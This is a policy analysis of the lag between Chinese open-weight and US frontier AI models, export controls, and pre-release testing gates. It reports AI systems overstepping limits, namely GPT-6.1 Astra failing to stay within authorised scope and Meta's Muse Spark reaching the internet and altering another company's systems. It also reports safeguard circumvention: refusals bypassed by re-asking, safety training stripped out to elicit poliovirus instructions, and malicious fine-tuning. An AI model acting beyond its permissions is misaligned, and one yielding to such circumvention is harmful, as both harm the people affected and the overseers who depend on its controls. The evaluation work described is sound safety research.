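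Kimi K3 had an even more mixed reception. The day after its release, when K3 had already beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of front-end coding, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and beat Fable 5 on 12 of them. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put K3 significantly below the most recent frontier models at hacking. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that it was about six months behind overall.

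### Is the lag shrinking?

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that open models catch up twice as fast in each generation. They divide recent history into three eras and use different benchmarks for each, because developers improve their scores on a benchmark until it no longer separates the models. For each era, they time how long open models took to match the first leading closed model.

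In the early era, OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo in March 2023, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B caught up almost 17 months later, in July 2024. In the reasoning era, an updated DeepSeek-R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months.

Three eras are too few to establish a trend, and only one of the two latest figures is close to half of 8.5. The measured lag also depends on when a model is judged to have caught up. The LessWrong analysis also measures from o1-preview, but counts the original R1, released in January 2025, as having matched it on several tests 4.3 months later. By that method, the lag was smallest when R1 came out and has grown since.

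Matching the first model of an era is also easier than matching the current frontier. OpenAI and Anthropic have released a new model every 51 days on average in the agentic era, so they had probably released about three more by the time K2.6 passed Opus 4.5. Mowshowitz thinks K3 was fewer months behind than earlier open models, but that "the months are denser now", meaning there is more progress in each one.

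In late November 2026, the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* projected that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. The projection adds the expected effect of tougher safeguards against distillation to Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months. The article also cites an Epoch AI estimate of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. It reports Artificial Analysis index scores of 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, but these can't be compared with earlier scores because Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method. A nine-month lag would not be new, since private benchmarks already showed a lag of eight to ten months in the spring.

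### Why the lag does not isolate the effect of the controls

Nobody can measure the effect of the controls directly, because nobody knows how Chinese developers would have done if they could buy any chip they wanted. The period before the controls is little help as a baseline, because the ECI data begin in January 2023 and the first controls date from October 2022. The Chinese lag peaked at 14 months in May 2024 and was shorter afterwards, although the United States kept tightening the rules, for instance by restricting sales of fast memory in December 2024. It is more likely that better methods, distillation and rented chips outweighed the controls than that stricter controls helped Chinese developers.

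Another problem with the open-weight lag is that it depends on what companies choose to publish. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b with open weights on 5 August 2025, and it scored 141 on Epoch AI's index. Two days later OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 150, but kept its weights private. Export controls did not limit either model. If OpenAI had published GPT-5's weights, the open-weight lag would have fallen to zero without any change to the chip rules.

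Closed developers also hold finished models for a while before release, so the lag between release dates can understate their lead. Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, and they estimate that Fable 5 came out about 114 days after Mythos finished training. If American companies spent longer on safety testing, the measured lag would shrink even if Chinese developers made no extra progress.

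The most explicit attempt to divide up the lag comes from 80,000 Hours. It sets the 13 months that a 16-fold shortage of computing power would imply against an actual lag of six and a half, and cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that distillation closes about half the gap, as if Chinese companies had four times as many chips. These numbers fit a simple formula in which the lag grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio R:

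lag in months = 13 × ln R / ln 16

With R = 16 the result is 13. Four times as many chips would reduce R to 4 and the result to 6.5. The fit is so neat that the half attributed to distillation may just be whatever compute didn't explain. It would then also include imitation of published methods, good engineering and benchmark tuning.

The formula also gives a rough idea of how much the controls might contribute to the lag. Every halving of China's computing power adds 13 / 4, or about three, months. Nobody knows how much computing power Chinese companies would have had without the controls. If they would have had twice as much, the controls account for about three months of the lag. If they would have had four times as much, the controls account for all of it.

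### What should happen after the November 2026 rule

The rule that limits how much computing power Chinese companies can rent abroad allows a better test, because it is an abrupt change with a known date. Before the rule, rented chips seem to have mattered a lot. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for developing Kimi K3.

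The effect should take a while to appear. Data centres with existing Chinese customers have until February 2027 to get a licence, and Moonshot has released a major model about every six months. Developers will have done much of the training for models that come out before the spring under the old conditions. The main explanations for the lag make different predictions:

| If the lag depends mainly on | It should | The change should be clearest in |
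|---|---|---|
| Compute | Widen from about mid-2027 | New flagship models, especially from companies that rent their chips |
| Distillation | Widen from late 2026, before the rule has much effect | Updates to existing models |
| Imitation of published methods | Stay about the same | No particular kind of model |
| Benchmark tuning | Stay about the same on public tests | The difference between public and private tests |

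The delay to GLM-5.5 began before the rule took effect and fits the distillation row, but the model's eventual release date may also reflect the rule. Kimi K4 may be a cleaner test of the effect of compute. The Business Times reports that Moonshot rents its computing power, mostly from overseas providers, and that capacity in China could not make up for losing it. If K4 still arrives close to the frontier in the first half of 2027, the rule will have mattered less than its supporters expect.

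A longer interval between releases raises the average lag even if each new model is as good as before. If a model is L months behind on release and the next one comes T months later, the average lag in between is

L + T / 2

For L = 4, lengthening the interval from six months to twelve raises the average from seven months to ten. This assumes that the frontier moves steadily and that no other company fills the gap between releases. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI will presumably fill some of it, so a delay at Moonshot alone should raise the overall lag by less than three months.

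The rule's effect could be too small to detect. By the logarithmic formula, losing all the rented chips, about 24% of China's computing power, would add about 1.3 months to the gap, less than the difference between the estimates from Epoch AI's two matching rules. ChinaTalk predicts six months, which would be much easier to detect and is plausible if the leading developers depend on large rented clusters far more than the average Chinese company does.

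A stable lag would be evidence against the controls only if Chinese developers had actually lost the computing power. Moonshot has reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, which suggests that the rule has some effect, but it is also looking for chips in Europe. According to 80,000 Hours, Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and design cards for AI in 2026, which fall just below the export limits. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips. If such substitutes made up for the rented chips, the lag would stay the same whether or not compute matters.

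The test also needs a fixed measure. CAISI's is a good candidate because it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results and included private ones. It found that American models tend to lead Chinese ones by about eight months. If rented computing power falls sharply, a much longer lag on the same tests in late 2027 would be good evidence that compute was holding Chinese developers back, while a lag still close to eight months would be evidence that it wasn't.

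### What a stable lag delays

If the controls work and hold the lag at eight months, every capability that appears in a closed model, including the dangerous ones, still reaches open models about eight months later. Stricter controls that lengthened the lag to eleven months would delay each one by three more months. To keep a capability out of open models permanently, the lag behind the model that introduced it would have to grow by a day every day.

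Hacking is the most immediate case. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had recorded, in Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A lag of four to seven months would put comparable open models between August and November. AISI warned that its measurements don't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps, and Kimi K3 fell well short in July. According to *GLM-5.2 is the new best open model*, Håvard Ihle, who runs the WeirdML benchmark, expects a Chinese model at the level of Mythos in less than a year, though he is very unsure.

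When such a model arrives, attackers will be able to use it more cheaply and with less supervision than the closed original. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though V4 Pro did not get as far. V4 Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but AISI got past this by asking again a few times.

AISI calls the lag "preparation time" for defenders, much like Toner's adaptation buffer. The lag may be much shorter for biological weapons. AISI says its cyber results can't be extended to other capabilities, and gpt-oss-120b nearly matched OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge, despite a lag of several months in general capability.

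A government also can't tell from an average lag whether the next open model is dangerous. Evaluators usually measure a model's lag after its developer has published the weights. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July 2026, three weeks after the model became available to download.

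## Would a release gate stop what compute controls let through?

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 came three weeks after the release, too late to affect it. A release gate would require that kind of test before the upload and give somebody the power to act on the result. Most of the gates that existed in late 2026 lacked either the early test or the power to act on it, and the American one excluded open-weight models.

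### Which gates exist, and whom they cover

The European Union has the strongest gate. Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to inspect and restrict models and to fine their developers. Open-weight models that pose systemic risk get no exemption. The AI Act treats a direct download as a way of putting a model on the EU market, so a developer in Beijing has the same duties as one in Paris. But because developers need no approval to publish, the Commission would usually restrict a model only after people had copies. Fines would also do little to deter a company that gives its weights away and sells nothing in Europe.

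The American gate acts earlier, but it is voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before release. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that earlier drafts set the period at 90 days and that AI companies will help define which models the review covers. David Sacks, an investor and adviser to President Trump, said the review should apply only to models that are a big step up in hacking ability. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, and gives the government no authority to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

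Within two weeks, the government had used other powers to restrict models. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) reports that it barred OpenAI from releasing its latest model to the public around the time it cut off Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It lifted both restrictions at the end of June. The OpenAI restriction was in effect a compulsory release gate, but officials improvised it. Leicht and Phillips-Robins, who work at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, doubt that a process with unknown standards and contested legal authority will make anyone reliably safer.

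Officials settled the details of the voluntary review in early August. It covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, according to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report. American open-weight models are exempt, and Chinese ones apparently are too, according to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026). MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, attributes the exemption partly to a campaign against proposed restrictions on Chinese open models, led by Nvidia and a new trade group, the Little Tech Association. He thinks they won more than they needed.

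The White House accord of 29 September 2026, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, applies to companies and not to particular models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms more bluntly as pressing ahead and self-policing. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the signatories agreed in December to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The accord covers some open-weight developers, since Meta and Nvidia both publish open-weight models, but none of these milestones requires a model to pass a test before release.

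| Gate | Force | Open-weight models | Foreign developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding, but developers need no approval before release | Covered | Covered if the model is available in the EU |
| US review before release | Voluntary, up to 30 days | Exempt | Not covered |
| White House accord | Voluntary controls and audits | Only through the companies that signed | None signed |
| Developers' own rules | Whatever the developer decides | Some | Some, including Z.AI |

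### Two decisions at OpenAI

OpenAI's 2025 test of gpt-oss may be the most thorough that any open-weight model has undergone before release. Eric Wallace and colleagues wanted to know how dangerous the model could become in the hands of a skilled attacker with plenty of computing power. They called their method malicious fine-tuning and described it when the weights came out.

OpenAI first rewarded gpt-oss for answering dangerous requests that it would normally refuse. The company then trained one copy for biology, using tasks related to creating biological threats and giving the model a web browser, and another for hacking, using exercises in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. Both copies did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might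 have raised biological capability slightly, and OpenAI published it.

Tse and colleagues recommend this kind of test for open weights, and no compute control would have required it. But OpenAI chose the tests, set the pass mark and judged the result, and the margin on practical biology was small.

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal. An AI agent with that fault might be asked to check one computer system and then access another without permission.

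GPT-6.1 Astra is a better example than gpt-oss of testing that distinguishes between models. OpenAI had released its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, to customers a few weeks earlier. A FLOP threshold would almost certainly have treated the two alike, but OpenAI told them apart by testing them. But GPT-6.1 Astra is a closed model, so OpenAI can reverse its decision at little risk. Holding back open weights is a harder commercial decision because the developer may have to do so permanently.

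### An official test of Kimi K3

Kimi K3 was officially tested before anyone could download it. Moonshot made the model available on its own servers on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of how well the model could hack.

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome into working attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, compared with an average of 76% for the leading American models. The leading American models reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target, in 20 of the 41 tasks, while K3 never reached it. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and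 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once somebody has given it a way in. Their simulation had no active defenders, so real networks would be harder to attack. K3's safeguards did not stop any of the attacks.

Whether a gate would have stopped K3 depends on the gate's standard. K3 was well behind the best closed models but better at hacking than any other open-weight model at the time. A gate that blocked only models close to the frontier would have let it through, while one that blocked any clear increase in what the public can download would have stopped it. Neither institute had the power to block the release. Moonshot then published the weights, as The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports.

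The test was also much narrower than OpenAI's test of gpt-oss. It covered hacking but not biology, and K3's overall hacking score came from a single benchmark because of how Moonshot hosted the model. The testers did not have the weights, so they could not retrain K3 to see how much more dangerous it could become. Moonshot's launch post, *Kimi K3*, reports results for coding, office work and vision. It lists three limitations, and the closest to a safety problem is that K3 may make decisions its user did not ask for.

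Still, Moonshot's schedule left 11 days between the model's first appearance and the deadline for releasing its weights. Moonshot launched its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 24 October and published the weights 12 days later, on 5 November. When developers offer a model on their own servers before publishing its weights, evaluators can test it in the interval. UK AISI and CAISI needed only a week of that time for a preliminary result, though a full examination with retraining would take longer.

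### What a late test can still do

AISI planned a fuller test of K3 for after the weights came out. Such a test can be very useful to defenders. If it finds that a free model can break into poorly maintained networks, companies know what to repair first, and governments know roughly how long they have before the next model does better. Leicht and Phillips-Robins describe how Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks used private access to Anthropic's Mythos to find and patch flaws in their own software, for which they may have needed only a few weeks.

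But testing a model after it is published can't change what attackers have. The results can still help defenders prepare, though much less in biology, where preparation takes far longer. If a test finds that a published model can help somebody make a pathogen, attackers can use the model the same day, so for that risk a late test is little better than none.

### How the two tools handle four releases

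The four tests from the first section, reach, timing, discrimination and durability, give different answers for different kinds of release.

A release gate is easiest to apply to an American open-weight model trained with ample compute, because the developer is subject to US law and the government can act before the weights are uploaded. Whether the gate identifies dangerous models depends on the quality of its tests, and malicious fine-tuning shows that good tests are possible. Compute controls do almost nothing in this case, because the developer can buy all the chips it wants and a FLOP threshold at most requires it to report or evaluate the model.

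The existing American review nonetheless leaves this case out. MacCarthy gives Meta as an example. During security testing, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet because of a contractor's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, weeks after it had opened the model to developers. It plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that should exempt the model from review.

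With a Chinese near-frontier model such as K3, the advantages are reversed. US chip controls can affect Moonshot months before it has a model to publish, but they can only slow it down, and they apply whether or not the model would be dangerous. An American release gate could test K3 more precisely but couldn't stop Moonshot from uploading it. The EU could make K3 harder to use in Europe.

Neither compute controls nor a release gate would stop someone from removing the safeguards from a model whose weights are already published. Doing so takes too little compute to trigger a chip limit or a FLOP threshold, and the person doing it has no reason to go to a regulator. MacCarthy reports that Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told a Chinese open-weight model without its safeguards that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked it how to make poliovirus, and the model answered. The example doesn't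 show whether the answer would have worked, but it does show that refusals are no protection when safeguards can be removed.

The only chance to stop such a modification is before the original model is released, by testing the worst version somebody could make of it. For an open-weight model, that test can remove the safeguards first and measure what the model can do without them. Some people argue that testing open-weight models is pointless because anyone can remove the safeguards, which is a good objection to testing the safeguards but not to this kind of test.

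More ambitious modifications take more compute, so chip controls can help limit them. K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more post-training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. It scores 74.7 on ExploitBench, according to a table reproduced by the Chinese technology news site IT之家 in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. That score can't be compared directly with K3's 32% from July because the testing conditions differ. But even if only part of the gain is real, the weights Moonshot published in July were a starting point for a model much better at hacking. Evaluators who passed K3 at a release gate on its July score would have underestimated what a well-equipped group could make of it by November.

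Small specialised models, such as those that design toxic molecules, need so little compute that chip controls don't affect them, and no American or EU threshold now specifically covers their field. Current release gates don't cover them either, because the American review tests closed models for hacking ability and the EU's rules for general-purpose models mainly concern systems that generate language. A law could create a gate for these models by naming their field. Testing them would probably be easier than testing a chatbot, since evaluators know which skill to look for, but finding all the university groups that might build one would be harder.

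| Release | Compute controls | Gates in force in late 2026 | What a compulsory US gate could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| US open-weight model, ample compute | May trigger reports or evaluation, but don't stop it | EU powers, OpenAI-style tests if the developer wants them | Stop the release |
| Chinese near-frontier model | Slow its training | EU powers within the EU, the developer's own rules | Restrict it on the US market |
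| Cheap modification of published weights | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, unless it held back the original |
| Small specialised model | Nothing | Nothing | Stop it, if the law covers the field and the regulator knows of the model |

### Where gates fail

Tests reveal only the capabilities that evaluators manage to draw out of a model. K3 completed the network attack once in ten attempts, so a tester who ran it only three times would probably have seen no success (a chance of 0.9^3, or about 73%, if the true rate is one in ten) and concluded that K3 couldn't do it. AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate open-weight models because it made no special effort to draw out their best performance.

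Release gates also act too late for some dangers. Meta's model caused damage during testing, and a model that exceeds its permissions can do so on the developer's own computers. GPT-6.1 Astra could still cause harm after OpenAI decided to keep it in-house. Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that rules about deployment miss some of the most serious future risks for this reason.

A release gate is hard to apply to hacking because the skill comes with ordinary programming ability. Regulators can take a developer's filters into account when they assess a closed model but not an open-weight one, so Leicht and Phillips-Robins fear that the standard for clearing a strong open model may become impossibly high. They want CAISI to develop tests for open-weight models now, so that the government has an alternative to a ban when it becomes alarmed.

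Moonshot tried to separate hacking skill from general coding skill by removing hacking-related data from K3.1 Pro's training and keeping the general coding data, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. This lowered the score on Moonshot's own hacking benchmark from 90.5% to 81.0%, a result nobody outside the company has verified. K3.1 Pro still does better than K3. The reduction is modest, and someone with the weights could try to restore the missing skill with further training. A version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 85.7% on the same benchmark. If DeepSeek publishes that version's weights, as it usually does, Moonshot's filtering will have done little to keep hacking ability from attackers.

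Any release gate that developers run themselves is under commercial pressure. Moonshot announced the dates for K3's and K3.1 Pro's weights at launch, and a promise like that gives a developer an incentive to find its model safe. Government gates face commercial pressure too. Industry lobbying helped to cut the American review from 90 days to 30, and Sacks praised the change because companies could now comply without delaying their releases. Large companies may sometimes want stricter rules out of self-interest. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* notes that OpenAI has called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models by CAISI, which would favour well-funded companies and might shut cheap Chinese models out of the American market.

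A country can enforce a release gate only within its own borders, and people disagree about how much that matters. MacCarthy would make passing a safety review a condition of access to the US market for both open and closed models. The US government can order Hugging Face to remove a dangerous model and forbid Amazon, Google and Microsoft to run it. He compares this to gun laws, which reduce harm even though some criminals still have guns. Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* argues instead that enforcing a ban on open models is futile and that governments should prepare for powerful open models that lack safeguards.

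A ban would probably work best on the largest models. K3.1 Pro is as large as K3, so most people who want to use it depend on a company to host it. A small model distilled from it would run on one machine, and people could share copies without any host. And a ban would mostly deter businesses, which have the least interest in misusing the model. A hostile government or a capable criminal group could download it elsewhere.

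China is best placed to stop Chinese companies from publishing model weights. In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for finding software flaws, according to The Indian Express, though the draft was still open for comment. If China adopts the controls and treats publishing weights as an export, Moonshot and DeepSeek would face a release gate that American law cannot impose on them, but it would cover only hacking.

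## Can compute controls make a release gate enforceable?

An American release gate cannot stop Moonshot from publishing a model, but Moonshot would struggle to train its next flagship without chips that need an American licence. Compute controls could therefore enforce a release gate instead of replacing it, if the US government supplied chips only to developers who agreed to let evaluators examine their models before they published the weights.

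### Conditions attached to chips

*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* (Burga, 2025) proposes a version of this that applies to the chips themselves. BIS would set tight export limits on chips that are easy to smuggle or misuse, and looser limits on chips with built-in security features. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a company in a middle tier of countries could have imported about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Burga points out that a smuggler can set up a shell company for a few thousand dollars and claim that allowance. He would cut it to 200 H100s in countries where chips seem likely to be diverted, and keep the higher limit for chips BIS had certified as secure.

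1,700 H100s would repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run in about ten weeks at the same pace per GPU, while 200 would need about 19 months.

To earn the certificate, a chipmaker would have to show that the chip resists tampering, and either that BIS can check which country it is in or that it slows down sharply when used for prohibited training. Checking the location is fairly simple: a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply, which places the chip to within tens or hundreds of miles. A smuggler could take the chip offline, but BIS would notice that it had stopped replying.

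Burga has a precedent for expecting companies to respond. In 2016 BIS exempted sensitive data from export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a high standard, and every major American cloud provider now offers services that meet the standard. Even so, he opposes selling certified chips to China or Russia, because a determined government might defeat the security features.

These licence conditions do not cover the model itself, so a developer could train a dangerous model on certified chips in an approved country and publish it the next day. The licence would also need to require testing before release.

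### Adding a condition about the model

The AI Diffusion Rule came close to having an enforceable release gate. According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, data-centre operators who wanted large numbers of chips abroad had to accept limits on what they trained. They needed permission to train the most advanced closed models outside a group of close allies, or for customers from outside it. They had to report their chips twice a year, keep records for five years and cooperate with audits. An outside assessor had to certify their security every year, and BIS could revoke their status if they broke the terms.

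The conditions required operators to guard model weights against theft, but they end with an exemption under which nothing in them could "apply to or prevent intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". The owner of the weights therefore remained free to publish them. The list could easily have included a duty to test models before release.

BIS, which Burga calls chronically underfunded and understaffed, could not do the testing itself. Burga would make chipmakers prove that their security features work, with other parts of government giving BIS technical help. Models could be handled similarly, with developers paying for tests and CAISI reviewing them. The January 2026 Federal Register rule on H200 sales to China already requires an independent laboratory to examine every shipment before it leaves the United States, although the laboratory examines only the chips, not any model.

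A Chinese developer would have to give its weights to a foreign government or to a laboratory that both governments trusted. For an open-weight model, this is a smaller concession than it seems, since the developer plans to publish the weights a few weeks later. The developer would lose more if it failed the test and had to keep the model private.

### What a breach would cost

No penalty can bring published weights back, so the threat has to work beforehand. In the simplest case, a developer has a financial reason to comply if

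p × V > G

The threat of losing access to American chips deters a developer from publishing a model that hasn't passed the test if pV > G. Here p is the developer's estimate of the chance that the government enforces the condition, V is how much more American chips are worth to the developer than the best alternative, and G is what it gains by publishing without passing the test. If G is $20 million and V is $100 million, the threat works when p is above 20%. If better Chinese chips cut V to $30 million, p has to exceed 67%.

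V is probably high while Huawei produces much less computing power than Nvidia, but V will fall if Chinese production grows. The chance of enforcement is also doubtful, because a government that has approved 879,000 chips for Chinese companies may hesitate to punish a customer.

Renting out chips gives the government more leverage than selling them. A chip that a developer owns keeps working after a breach, so the government can only withhold the next shipment, while a cloud company can cut off a customer the same day. Since November 2026, large rentals abroad to Chinese companies have needed a licence, which BIS considers case by case, so it could make testing a condition of the licence. That condition would have to outlast the rental, or a developer could finish training, let the contract end and then publish the model untested.

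Compute controls also provide no leverage over people who need too few chips to require a licence, such as anyone who strips the safeguards from a published model.

### What a chip could prove

A chip that enforced rules itself would make the threat of punishment less important. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) examine one such proposed technology, flexHEG, for the British research agency ARIA. A "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip would produce verifiable claims about what the chip has done or will do. It could also enforce rules, for instance by blocking operation without a current licence. A sealed enclosure would protect both and disable the device if anyone tampered with it.

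In principle, such chips could confirm how many operations a training run took and that the evaluators' test program ran on exactly the model the developer plans to publish. They could also keep the weights encrypted until the evaluators approved.

Compute controls could not show whether the model was dangerous. A chip performs much the same arithmetic whether a model is explaining a recipe or a nerve agent, so the verdict depends entirely on the test. If evaluators ran too few attempts and missed a rare success, as they could have done with Kimi K3, the chip would accurately certify the result, but the conclusion would still be wrong. After publication, the weights would run on ordinary hardware, where the chip's guarantees no longer apply.

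Leaks are a weak point as well. Aarne and Petrie note that training a powerful model in secret would take many compromised devices, whereas extracting a finished model might take only one. They suggest that inspectors examine a random sample of new devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If s is the share they examine and n the number of compromised devices, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − s)^n

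Sampling would have a 63% chance of catching at least one device in a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, but if there were only one compromised device, the chance would be 0.1%. Aarne and Petrie propose other safeguards, such as cameras in factories and assigning devices to customers at random, so security would not depend on sampling alone.

FlexHEG is still a proposal. Security modules and tamper-resistant casings exist, and Aarne and Petrie think a basic version could spread relatively quickly. But manufacturers built the existing parts for commercial customers, who face weaker attackers than a government would, and physical protection is less mature than cryptography. Governments would also worry about hidden weaknesses, like those people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of planting in two encryption standards. Rival countries could design the device together, or each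 could build a guarantee processor and have the device lock if their results differed. The scheme would need an international body to inspect factories and keep a register of chips, including the AI chips already in use that lack the mechanism.

### Does it suffice to govern the frontier?

Aarne and Petrie accept that some people would still get small amounts of computing power outside the system, but they argue that the system could probably still govern the most powerful models. They consider those models likely to pose the greatest risks to international security.

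The reply works best for dangers that come from having the strongest model, such as a decisive military advantage or an AI system that escapes human control. It also works to some extent for hacking, where defenders with better models may find and fix flaws first.

Compute controls work poorly for a fixed capability, such as helping a novice to make a pathogen. Suppose training a model with that capability takes 10^26 FLOP today. Sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored, can perform about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, or one two-hundredth of that amount. If the requirement falls sixfold a year, in about three years those 16 chips could train such a model with a year of computing. At a threefold rate the wait is nearly five years, and at a sixteenfold rate about two. The controls could still work perfectly for frontier models, which would be far more advanced by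 then.

Aarne and Petrie expect governments to monitor and renegotiate the thresholds, which would help for a while. They also think consumer graphics cards could probably stay exempt, but Chinese companies already buy these cards for AI in large numbers, and an exemption would become harder to justify as training got cheaper.

A release gate enforced through chip controls could still catch the first model to reach a dangerous capability and give defenders some warning. That benefit comes from the test, and the chip controls ensure that the developer submits to it.

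### The control on closed weights

The United States has also applied export law to models directly. The AI Diffusion Rule added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the list of controlled items, under ECCN 4E091. According to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), the threshold was 10^26 training operations. Companies would have needed authorisation to send such weights to most countries, with exceptions for companies from the United States and close allies.

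The entry also covered certain weights trained abroad on chips made with American technology, so a foreign model could fall under American law because of the hardware used to train it. A release gate for foreign developers would need the same kind of legal link.

But the control did not cover open weights at all. It also left out any closed model weaker than the best open one, even if training it took more than 10^26 operations. If matching the best open model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a company could have sent a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP anywhere under this entry without a licence. Each stronger open release would have exempted more closed models.

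ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* traces the exemption for open-weight models to the general principle that export rules don't apply to published technology. Models built on open weights were controlled only if the extra training used more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations, or more than a quarter of the compute used to train the most advanced open model, whichever was higher. The minimum threshold of 2.5 × 10^25 operations is more than seven times the total used to train DeepSeek-V3.

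The Commerce Department never enforced the control on model weights, but it remained in the regulations until the November 2026 rule removed it. GAO, Congress's audit office, found in its decision *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect in May 2026.

### The order on Mythos and Fable

In June 2026 the department issued an order that targeted access to models rather than their weights. The order differed from the earlier control in almost every respect.

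| | ECCN 4E091 | Order of 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What needed a licence | Sending weights abroad | Giving any foreign person access |
| Models covered | Closed models, by training compute | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, by name |
| Use through an interface | Not restricted | Restricted |
| Companies from allied countries | Mostly exempt | Covered |
| Open-weight models | Exempt | Not covered |
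| Enforcement | None | 18 days |

The order reached Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department relied on its powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might help foreign military intelligence. The second power is tied to certain countries, including China and Russia, but the order applied to foreigners everywhere.

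The order also treated the use of a model over the internet as an export. BIS had taken the opposite view of remote software in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the department's reading a considerable stretch, because someone who sends Fable a prompt never sees its weights or code. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The department withdrew the order a week later, so the legal question may remain open.

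On 26 June the Commerce Department restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed under the order until 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, according to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026).

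The order began as a recall, since Fable was already public, and became a release gate when Anthropic needed approval to bring the models back. Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* reports that Anthropic also agreed to work with the government on future model releases. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 case was closer to an ordinary gate, because the White House asked OpenAI before the public launch to limit the model to approved partners. Gold describes this as a request, which OpenAI accepted, though it objected to the process as a long-term default.

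The order had serious defects as a release gate. The government had published no standard for the models to meet. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

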